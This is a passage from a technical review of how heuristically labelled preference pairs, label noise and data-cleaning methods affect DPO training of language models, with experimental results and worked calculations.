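The quality of the chosen responses mattered too. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote them, the student improved less than expected from the gap, probably because this model is much weaker than the student. Once the chosen responses reached the student's level, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already gone through SFT on strong data, so further SFT may have had little to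 add.

Two datasets left the student worse than it started. Both used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good answers.

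A narrow gap can't fully account for the damage. The 72B model leads the 32B model, so the gap between the 32B and 14B models must be narrower than the gap between the 72B and 14B models. But the dataset that preferred the 32B model's responses over the 14B model's did no harm.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on maths problems. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, while the chosen ones came from increasingly capable models, up to Nemotron-49B. GPT-OSS-120b, acting as judge, rated every response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. On that quality, the gap grew from 0.96 with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

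Scores on maths benchmarks hardly changed as the gap between the chosen and rejected models grew, but scores on science and coding kept rising. The maths results look like the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, while the others suggest that a plateau on familiar tasks can hide progress elsewhere. However, the rejected model stayed the same, so the gap widened only when the chosen responses improved, and the strongest chosen model was much stronger than the student. The higher scores could therefore have come from either the wider gap or the better chosen responses.

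### What the student learns from the difference

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, datasets with fewer wrong labels did not consistently help more. All seven size-labelled datasets from the paper's audit improved Qwen3-8B, but by very different amounts. The three maths datasets had nearly the same accuracy on separable pairs, about two thirds, but raised the average score by 4.7, 2.2 and 0.8 points. Among the search datasets, the one from the Llama models had the most accurate labels but gave the smallest gain, 0.2 points.

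The responses in a preference pair can differ in more than correctness. To test how much correctness matters, Lee and colleagues sampled responses to 3,500 maths problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pair. Nemotron-8B scored 71.1% on maths before this training. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one incorrect answer to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Preferring incorrect answers to correct ones gave a score between these, so the model improved even when every label contradicted the answer key.

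Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer, but this doesn't follow from their experiment. They don't describe a rule for deciding which of two correct responses to prefer. If the choice was arbitrary, the preferred responses had no better reasoning on average, yet those pairs helped too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on this kind of text, whichever response is preferred. A run with randomly ordered pairs would be a useful control. All the differences are also small.

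In another of their experiments, Nemotron-8B was trained on pairs in which s1-7B's response was preferred to s1-3B's, without checking either answer. It improved about as much as it did with pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, in which a verifier had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. The same doubt applies here, because both responses in each DeepSeek-R1 pair came from the same model and may have differed little apart from correctness. The result shows that preferring the larger model's response without checking answers can match one reasonable use of a stronger model's data, but not that it matches the best use.

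Their better evidence for reasoning quality comes from an experiment that used it to select pairs. They took the pairs that preferred s1-32B to s1-3B and kept those with the largest gaps on one of the five qualities. Selecting for steps that follow from each other worked most consistently, and 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat all 16,500. But a 120-billion-parameter judge first has to rate every response, which gives up much of the saving that makes the size rule attractive.

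The search experiments in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* show more directly how a student picks up the behaviour of the models that produced its preference pairs. A language model labelled the behaviour of several trained students on 500 questions, and the researchers checked its labels. Before preference training, Qwen3-8B verified information in 57.2% of cases and adapted its search to what it had found in 23.6%. After training on pairs from Search-R1, a family of models trained to search, it adapted its search in 88.9% of cases but verified information in 5.3%. Pairs from Qwen3 models instead raised verification to 75.9% and lowered adaptive search to 14.7%.

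The student trained on the Search-R1 pairs nearly stopped checking what it found, but its average search score still rose by 3.0 points, so a benchmark average would not have revealed the change. This looks similar to the heading experiment, except that the behaviours affected matter more. Training can also damage a behaviour that the pairs favour. After filtering, the only badly formatted responses left in the pairs were rejected ones, but in early runs DPO still lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Switching to ORPO, which adds an SFT term on the chosen responses, returned the share to 97%.

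### Weaker rejected responses with verified labels

The source of the rejected response matters even when every label is correct. Cai and colleagues first trained each student with SFT on working programs by GPT-4o, then used DPO to make it prefer other working GPT-4o programs to failed ones. The failed programs came from the original student, the student after SFT, or a smaller model. The table shows success rates on held-out coding problems. The control is further SFT on the same chosen programs.

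| Student | Further SFT, no DPO | Failures of the original student | Failures of the student after SFT | Failures of the best smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 58.5% (0.5B) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 62.6% (3B) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 65.5% (7B) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 67.5% (7B) |

Choosing the best smaller model after seeing the results makes the last column look slightly better than it should, but all 18 combinations of a student with a smaller Qwen model did better than both versions that used the student's own failures. For the three smaller students, DPO against their own failures did worse than no DPO.

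Cai and colleagues attribute this to how probable the rejected response is under the reference model. A student's own failures are often near misses that it is likely to produce, and these may offer little useful contrast. To test this without changing the source of the failures, they took eight failed programs per problem from the 1.5B model and used either the less or the more probable ones as rejected responses. The compared programs passed the same fraction of unit tests and had similar lengths. The 14B student reached 63.1% with the less probable failures and 61.9% with the more probable ones.

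Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the particular mistake. When the researchers moved failed programs to other problems, which they also failed, the 7B student scored 58.7%, about the same as with the original problems (58.5%) and better than with gibberish (57.4%). Shuffled tokens from those programs also gave better results than gibberish. But keeping the failed programs with their own problems raised the 72B student's score by 1.2 points. Students seem to learn partly what weak programs look like in general, without comparing two solutions to the same problem.

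This experiment suggests that a general difference between two sources can help a student if the difference is relevant to the task, though many differences between models aren't. The experiment doesn't test the size rule.

### When the student learns to recognise the source

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a single pair of models gives the student an easy shortcut. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones, then guessing the label from that feature alone, and tossing a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

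$$\frac12+\frac{|p_c-p_r|}{2}.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Bullet points then predict the label 75% of the time. Correctness predicts it only 60.5% of the time in the invented example, where the larger model solved 76 of 100 questions and the smaller one 55. For real maths datasets in which the larger model led by 6 to 8 points, the figure would be 53% or 54%. A student that learns to favour bullet points would therefore fit the labels better than one that learns arithmetic.

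As with other systematic errors, adding more pairs from the same two models won't remove the shortcut, and an overall average can hide it. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one for maths and fewer for stories, the differences may cancel out across the dataset. A student can still learn both patterns, because maths questions are easy to distinguish from requests for stories.

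Curci and colleagues found that the stronger model in some pairs usually wrote the longer response. Qwen3-4B did so in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and Gemma 2 27B in 87% of its pairs with the 9B model. For OLMo 2 7B and 1B, the figure was 48%. In a dataset built from many models and labelled by a judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. Formatting can also distinguish chosen from rejected responses. For school maths answers, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, had an 83% chance of ranking a random chosen response above a random rejected one for one pair of models, and a 100% chance for another. One of these was an OLMo 2 pair with almost no difference in length.

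They then trained six open chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All six improved on average over seven benchmarks when trained on the judge-labelled dataset. They were also trained on the same prompts with responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, with the larger model's response labelled as better. Three then got worse, and the other three either stayed about the same or improved much less than with the judge-labelled data. Data from other model pairs in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families also gave much worse average results than the judge-labelled data.

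The researchers repeated the comparison with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the prompts had been collected. Its average score over four benchmarks was 38.75. The judged data raised that score by 4.80 points, while size-labelled pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average.

This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores by an average of 6.1 points on nearly the same four benchmarks, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain the disagreement. The student's size might matter, though Curci and colleagues also got poor results with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The source models seem a more likely cause. Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B as a single pair. In the dataset built from that pair, the chosen responses were on average shorter than the rejected ones, so training on it at least wouldn't have rewarded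 longer responses. The obvious next experiment is to run that pair through Curci and colleagues' setup.

They also don't show that the shortcuts caused the poor results. Part of their evidence is that, during training, students ranked the chosen response higher about 27% more often with size-labelled pairs than with judged ones. A shortcut would have this effect, but so would a large, real quality gap, which is easier to learn than a judge's close decisions. It would be more informative to compare how often the student agrees with the labels to how often the labels are right. If the size rule is right on 80% of separable pairs, and the student agrees with the label on 95% of new ones, the student must be repeating the rule's mistakes on at least 15% of them, which would be hard to do without recognising which model wrote each response.

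Curci and colleagues tested this indirectly by using more varied source models, without adding a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. A middle-tier model could write either the chosen or the rejected response, so the traits of its writing are a poor guide to the label.

| Student | Change in average score, single pairs | Change in average score, nine models |
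|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four students did better with the mixture, though still much worse than with the judged data. This gives some support to the shortcut explanation. However, the researchers ranked the nine models partly by IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the improvement was largest on that test. Some of the improvement may come from choosing responses by models that are good at following instructions, rather than from variety.

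In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training Qwen3-8B on all four size-labelled search datasets together gave an average score of 52.8, slightly below the 53.7 from the best dataset alone. Each model in the pool wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, so its habits were still a clue to the label. Training a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each dataset and merging the four raised the average to 58.0. Merging also kept the student's habits more balanced. A student with only the Search-R1 and Qwen3 adapters merged verified information in 61.2% of cases and adapted its search in 56.7%.

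Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, used the size rule and found that its pairs and judge-labelled pairs provide complementary signals. This is a reason to combine the two, but not much evidence that the size rule can replace a judge.

### When model strength is a safe guide

Size is useful only as a stand-in for ability, so it can mislead across model families. On Curci and colleagues' benchmarks, Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen1.5-4B with half the parameters. Similarly, on four of the five qualities rated in Lee and colleagues' data, Nemotron-4B had a larger advantage over the same rejected responses than s1-14B did. A very large difference in size may still be enough to choose pairs across families. Curci and colleagues saw an improvement when they mixed three families but took every chosen response from a model with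 at least 27 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model with at most 9 billion.

Within a family, the two models should also have learned the task in the same way. The main counterexample is the ZeroSearch pair, whose two models may have trained on tasks of different difficulty. Training on that pair lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The researchers saw a similar failure with SSRL, another method that trains search models without a real search engine. These results are weak on their own. MuSiQue scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points when the researchers retrained other students with different random seeds, so the 1.3-point drop could be chance. The label audit covered only the seven datasets that helped, so it did not check whether the larger ZeroSearch model gave better answers than the smaller one.

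The evidence therefore favours ordering two models by their scores on the task, with parameter count as a fallback for closely related models. The gap between their scores should be clear, but the 0.55-point threshold comes from one student, one family of sources and one judge, so there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. The model that supplies the chosen responses shouldn't be much weaker than the student. If both models are much stronger than the student, a developer should check whether the chosen responses become less likely during training.

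A wide gap in ability doesn't protect against shortcuts, since the weaker model's responses may also be very different in style. For each kind of prompt, a developer can compare the lengths of the two models' responses before training and test how well a simple classifier tells them apart by formatting alone. High accuracy is a good reason to use more sources or remove the distinguishing formatting, though it doesn't prove that training will fail.

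A developer can check the labels without a judge by training a second student on the same pairs with every label reversed, though this takes more computing time. In the experiment with the 8B Llama model's own answers, the original order raised the average score and the reversed order lowered it, as expected if the ordering carries useful information. If both orders help by a similar amount, the developer has probably found useful training text but has little reason to trust the labels.

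## What wrong labels cost, and whether to remove, flip or reweight them

When two models supply the preference pairs, the label error rate changes along with the models' strength and the length and style of their responses, so it's hard to attribute a poor result to wrong labels alone. A cleaner experiment keeps the responses fixed and deliberately mislabels some of the pairs.

### How performance falls as the noise rate rises

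Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. To know which labels were wrong, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and grouped them at random into four pairs. They labelled these pairs with error rates of up to 50% and trained the T5 model on them with DPO. They then used the reward model to count how often the trained model's response beat one from the same model before DPO.

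Below a noise rate of 30%, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%. When half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, training did slight harm.

The theory of random flips predicts a curve of this shape. For near ties, it equates $n$ pairs with a flip rate of $\eta$ to about $n(1-2\eta)^2$ clean pairs. Raising the noise from 0% to 10% is then like halving the dataset 0.6 times, while going from 30% to 40% halves it twice, and going from 40% to 45% halves it twice more. If each halving lowers performance by about the same amount, performance falls slowly at first and then steeply as noise increases.

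Wang and colleagues flipped labels in existing dialogue and summarisation datasets and had GPT-5 compare each trained model with its SFT starting point. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with ordinary DPO on the dialogues, the win rate was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% after they flipped 20% and 69.8% after they flipped 40%. The true noise rates were higher than 20% and 40%, because people had already labelled some pairs wrongly. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would give a noise rate of 32%, and flipping 40% would give 44%, because some flips correct existing errors.

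In the audits of the size rule, 11% to 16% of separable search pairs and about a third of separable maths pairs had wrong labels. If those errors acted like random ones, the search data would lie on the shallow part of the curve and the maths data near the point where it steepens.

### Reweighting and reversing labels during training

Gao and colleagues found that making training more cautious overall did not reduce the harm from wrong labels. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its reference, sometimes increased the harm. Higher dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results clearly worse. More targeted methods change how much each pair counts.

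Unbiased DPO, the loss proposed by Wang and colleagues, reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. With an assumed noise rate of 20%, a pair whose label contradicts the model by a margin of 2 has a gradient weight of 0.23, compared with 0.88 under DPO. At a margin of 4, the weights are 0.05 and 0.98. This limits the damage from a wrong label when the model already ranks the pair correctly, but it also means that training hardly corrects the model when it is confidently wrong and the label is right.

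The table gives the win rates for Llama 3.2 3B. Robust DPO is the corrected loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and Dr.DPO is another loss designed for unreliable labels. IPO is a DPO variant that trains each implicit margin towards a fixed target.

| Loss | Dialogue, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Summaries, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
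| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Unbiased DPO lost 5 points on dialogue when 40% of the labels were flipped, while DPO lost nearly 16. But on summaries, unbiased DPO led DPO by 14 points even with no labels flipped, and so did IPO, which has no correction for wrong labels. Part of the advantage may therefore come from keeping margins from growing without limit, which would help with clean labels too.

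Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and let training reverse a label. Their method, posterior label correction, gives every pair three weights, for the possibilities that its label is right, that it is the wrong way round, and that the pair is a tie. It works as follows:

1. Compute the pair's implicit margin $m$, subtract a running average of recent margins, and divide by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, measures how strongly the model agrees with this label compared with other labels.
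2. Compute $e^{z/0.55}$ for a right label, $e^{-z/0.55}$ for a reversed one and $e^{-|z|/1.15}$ for a tie. Multiply each by a fixed starting weight and scale the three results so that they add up to one.
3. Use these weights to mix the DPO loss on the label, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is smallest when the model has no preference.
4. Blend this mixture with ordinary DPO, giving it a larger share when one of the three weights dominates. For the first 7% of training its share is zero, and later it can reach 85%.

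If the three starting weights are equal, a pair with $z=-1.5$ gets a weight of 98% for a reversed label, and training pushes mainly against the label. At $z=0$ each possibility has a weight of one third, so none dominates and the pair gets the ordinary DPO update. This is odd because the method treats a margin near zero as evidence of a tie. With these starting weights, a tie can never outweigh both alternatives. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the tie's average weight was at most about 10%, so the method mostly chooses between a label and its reverse.

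Subtracting the running average can also make training push against labels that match the model's own ranking. If the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has $z=-1$, and its reversed label gets a weight of 91%. Yet the model ranks this pair the same way as the original label, only by a smaller margin than average.

The method still did well when the researchers flipped labels at random. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained with each loss, beat the same model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering.

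| Labels flipped | Posterior label correction | ROPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.9 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| 5% | 66.9 | 55.6 | 51.3 |
| 10% | 65.6 | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| 20% | 71.3 | 65.0 | 43.1 |
| 30% | 61.9 | 56.9 | 33.8 |

These figures come from only 80 prompts, so each has a 95% margin of about 10 points, and the rise at 20% noise is probably chance. The table also has no row for ordinary DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much the flips hurt DPO. A second test shows this indirectly, by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the researchers' method on two other datasets and comparing it with ordinary DPO on the same labels. With the original labels, their method won 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5%, and ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. So at that noise rate, reversing suspect labels worked much better than trusting every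 label, but only slightly better than ROPO's treatment of them.

Another option is to discard a doubtful label and keep the two responses. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generation, where one picture may look better while the other matches the prompt more closely. The method first trains a model on pairs whose labels a committee of scoring models supports on every criterion. The trained model then labels the conflicting pairs, and training repeats with the enlarged set. Two rounds give most of the benefit.

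Liu and colleagues found that a larger committee gave better results. Expanding it from two scoring models to five raised the trained model's score on ImageReward, one of the added models, from 0.417 to 0.563. This could mean only that the pairs taught the model to produce outputs that ImageReward scores highly. The trained model's score on MPS also rose with every addition, from 10.399 to 10.554, which is better evidence of improvement because MPS was not on the committee.

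### Whether random flips resemble a heuristic's mistakes

Most of these experiments flip every label with the same probability. Gao and colleagues suggest that such flips represent the mistakes of heuristic labels. This seems doubtful for the size rule, whose mistakes depend on the task, how close the two responses are, and the tendencies of the two models.

Gao and colleagues also tested two more realistic patterns of label noise. In one, the labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model with adjustable randomness, so it mostly errs on close pairs. In the other, it ranks responses by their true scores plus independent, normally distributed errors, as an imperfect reward model might. At the same noise rate, both did about as much harm as random flips.

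Reaching a high noise rate in the Bradley–Terry pattern takes so much randomness that errors spread far more evenly across close and wide pairs. Errors on close pairs might be expected to do less harm, because the two responses are nearly equal in quality. On summaries, with the settings that produce 20% noise, the labeller gets a pair with a reward gap of 3 wrong about 3% of the time. With the settings for 40% noise, it gets the same pair wrong 32% of the time.

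Whether filtering helped depended on the noise pattern. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores were far enough apart that Bradley–Terry gave the better response at least an 80% chance of winning. This removed more than half the data but improved results for both realistic patterns at every noise rate. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among pairs with a wide score gap as among close ones. A 99% threshold left too little data and made results worse.

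This filter is ideal because it uses the same scores that define the correct labels. It selects pairs only by the gap between their scores, without checking the labels. Comparing each label with the scores would have caught every error. A developer's own reward model would measure the gap less accurately, and some of the close pairs removed would be correctly labelled and useful.

None of the three patterns includes systematic errors, such as consistently marking padded answers as better, and more data doesn't average these out. Wang and colleagues argue that their loss also works when the noise rate varies from pair to pair, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. But the assumed rate has to be below one half, so the argument doesn't cover a group of prompts on which most labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of a larger model that pads short answers.

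A test by Cho and colleagues shows how much it can matter which labels are flipped. They measured how often a flipped pair got a higher weight for a reversed label than an untouched pair did, where 50% is chance. The figure was 73% when they flipped 20% of labels at random, but 49% at the same noise rate when they flipped "hard" pairs, a term the paper does not define. When they flipped hard pairs at a 5% noise rate, it was 29%, so the flipped pairs usually got a lower weight for reversal than the untouched ones. Some untouched labels are also wrong, which blurs the comparison for both ways of flipping.

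A direct test of the size rule would use maths questions with an answer key. One copy of the dataset would keep the rule's mistakes. Another would have every label corrected and then the same share flipped at random. If the first copy produced a worse model, experiments with random flips would be understating how much a heuristic's wrong labels harm the model.

### When removal should beat flipping

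A developer who suspects some labels are wrong can remove those pairs or flip their labels before training. Suppose a rule labels 80% of pairs correctly, and a judge flags every pair where it disagrees with the rule. The judge's errors are independent of the rule's. Flipping all the flagged labels gives the dataset the judge's labels, so it becomes as accurate as the judge. Removing the flagged pairs leaves only those where the rule and the judge are both right or both wrong.

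If the rule is right with probability $a$ and the judge with probability $j$, removal keeps a share $aj+(1-a)(1-j)$ of the original pairs. A share $aj$ of the original pairs is both kept and correctly labelled. The last two columns below convert each result into clean pairs, using the same factor as before. Without cleaning, 100 pairs are equivalent to 36 clean ones.

| Judge's accuracy | Pairs left after removal | Accuracy after removal | Clean-pair value, removal | Clean-pair value, flipping |
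|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 of 100 | 90% | 40 | 16 |
| 80% | 68 of 100 | 94% | 53 | 36 |
| 90% | 74 of 100 | 97% | 66 | 64 |
| 95% | 77 of 100 | 99% | 73 | 81 |

Flipping helps only if the judge is more accurate than the rule, and it beats removal only if the judge is right more than about 91% of the time. Removal works with a less accurate judge, but one that is right less than about two thirds of the time would discard so many good labels that not cleaning would be better. If GPT-4o was only about as accurate as the rule, that would also explain why Geng and colleagues gained nothing by switching to its labels.

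The calculation treats every pair as equally useful and every error as a reversed label. Real datasets also contain pairs that would teach the model little, whichever response was labeled better.

### Thirteen ways to clean a preference dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of removal and flipping. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets whose labels come from people, language models or both. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, first by SFT on the chosen responses and then by DPO on the pairs.

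Eight of the methods look for suspect labels. In two, GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10 and flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Another two train eight models on the dataset itself, average the rewards these models give each response, and flag the pairs in which the chosen response leads the rejected one by the least. Yeh and Li tried flagging 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and report the best result, which makes this approach look slightly better than it is. Like Cleanlab's classifier, the eight models can learn any consistent bias in the labels they check.

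The other four of these methods use six public reward models. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. Some of the methods flag a pair only if all six models vote against its label, and the others if at least four do. If each reward model were right 80% of the time, with independent errors, four or more would vote against a wrong label 90% of the time and against a right one only 1.7% of the time. In practice the errors surely overlap, since reward models share training data and biases.

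Five methods use other criteria. Two keep only 6,000 prompts, selected for complexity or variety, without checking the labels. The other three measure how much a prompt helps a model predict its response, and two of them compare the chosen and rejected responses on that measure.

A reward model that took no part in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses. Its average scores are comparable only within a dataset.

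| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
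| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removal by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Five of the ways to flag pairs have both a removal and a flipping version. Across the datasets, removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons between the two versions. Compared with no cleaning, removal raised the reward in 13 of 20 cases and flipping in only 3.

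Removing the pairs flagged by the GPT-4o judge worked better than flipping them, as the earlier calculation predicts if the judge is no more accurate than the labels. The same result is more surprising for the majority vote. If six independent reward models were each 80% accurate and 20% of the dataset's labels were wrong, 93% of the flagged labels would be wrong and flipping them would work better. So either the reward models make many of the same mistakes, or the flagged pairs have faults that flipping can't repair.

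Yeh and Li favour the second explanation. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so neither deserves to be labelled as chosen. Some of the flagged labels were already right, and flipping made them wrong.

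They also suggest that the majority vote beats the single judge because it catches more pairs with two harmful responses. They argue that the single judge keeps the label on such a pair about half the time, while the six reward models give mixed votes, which makes removal more likely. But if each reward model's vote is effectively a coin toss, at least four of the six go against the label only 34% of the time, and a three-to-three split keeps the pair. The majority vote would therefore remove fewer of these pairs than a judge that flags half of them. It could remove more if the reward models consistently favor one harmful response over the other, but then their votes would not be mixed.

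Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts discarded more than 96% of Anthropic-HH without checking a label, yet it achieved over half the gain of the majority vote. This supports the idea that prompts matter, though the gain may instead have come from training on less data, which could have kept the model closer to a good starting point. A dataset with pairs removed at random would help to distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

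The comparison may also put flipping at a disadvantage, because Yeh and Li repeat SFT on each cleaned dataset. Flipping a label therefore changes which response the model imitates before DPO starts. If both responses are poor, or if the flip was a mistake, the harm begins during SFT.

Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found that flipping labels helped. Without flipping, their method's average win rate for models trained on UltraFeedback fell from 59.0% to 51.6%, and a version that only gave doubtful pairs less weight reached 53.4%. However, these averages cover only four of their seven evaluation sets, chosen because the versions differed most clearly on them. On two of the sets left out, the full method had lost to ordinary DPO, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%. Their method also flips labels gradually as the model learns, so it may avoid some mistakes that flipping in advance would make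 permanent.

### How much the benchmark's scores can show

Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the response of the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as that of the model trained on the original data. Ties count as successes, so 0.5 is not the break-even point. If two equally good models tie on a share $t$ of prompts and split the rest evenly, the rate is

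$$t+\frac{1-t}{2}=\frac12+\frac t2.$$

With ties on 30% of prompts, cleaning that changed nothing would have a win-tie rate of 0.65. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, the win-tie rate was above 0.5 in 45 of 52 cases, but the average reward rose in only 22.

On UltraFeedback, removal by reward gap had a win-tie rate of 0.68, but the average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889. When Yeh and Li replaced DPO with CPO, a related training method, removal by majority vote had a win-tie rate of 0.705 on HelpSteer2, but the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. GPT-4o and the reward model may apply different criteria, but a high tie rate could produce the same pattern without any real improvement. The win-tie rate also comes from only 200 prompts, so a rate of 0.68 has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too wide to rank most of the methods.

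Average reward has its own weakness, since reward models both clean the data and grade the result. The main grading model was not one of the six that voted, but it may share their biases. If all of them score longer or more cautious answers higher, the vote will remove pairs that label the shorter or less cautious answer as better, and the trained model will get a higher grade whether or not those labels were wrong. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. The majority vote still did best in most cases, but under one of the two models, none of the 13 methods improved the score on UltraFeedback.

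Some results are also hard to explain by label quality. The pairs that all six reward models vote against are a subset of the pairs that a majority votes against. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only that subset cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.478. If most of the pairs in the subset had wrong labels, removing them should have helped. The pattern on HelpSteer2 is the same but smaller.

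Yeh and Li repeated the DPO experiment with four more base models. Removal by majority vote raised the average reward in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The first two datasets contain many prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, so part of the improvement may come from removing labels that conflict with how the reward models score safety. A developer may want that, but it isn't the same as correcting random mistakes.

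Running the vote on the 160,000 pairs of Anthropic-HH took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, and Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o's verdicts would cost about 350 dollars. This is cheap compared with human labelling, but it requires a judge, which heuristic labels were supposed to replace. Using a judge may still be worthwhile for the size rule, since one that isn't accurate enough to supply the labels can be accurate enough to remove some of the bad ones.

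Yeh and Li acknowledge that their experiments can't show how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it flagged. Whether to remove or flip flagged pairs depends largely on those two numbers, which a developer can estimate by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs against trusted labels.

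## Selection with the help of trusted labels

Developers can use trusted labels to measure how often a heuristic is wrong and to decide which pairs to keep, correct or drop. "Label-assisted selection" describes this selection in general rather than one method. Some versions need a trusted label for every response, while others use a small labeled share of the data to train a model that labels the rest.

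### Checking both answers

The simplest version needs a reference answer for every prompt. A script checks both responses and keeps the pair only if the chosen response is right and the rejected one is wrong.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses from two sources, and the heuristic marks one source's responses as better. That source is right 70% of the time, the other is right 50% of the time, and their successes are independent. The check sorts the pairs into four groups.

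| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs | Verdict on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 350 | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | Reversed |
| Right | Right | 350 | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | None |

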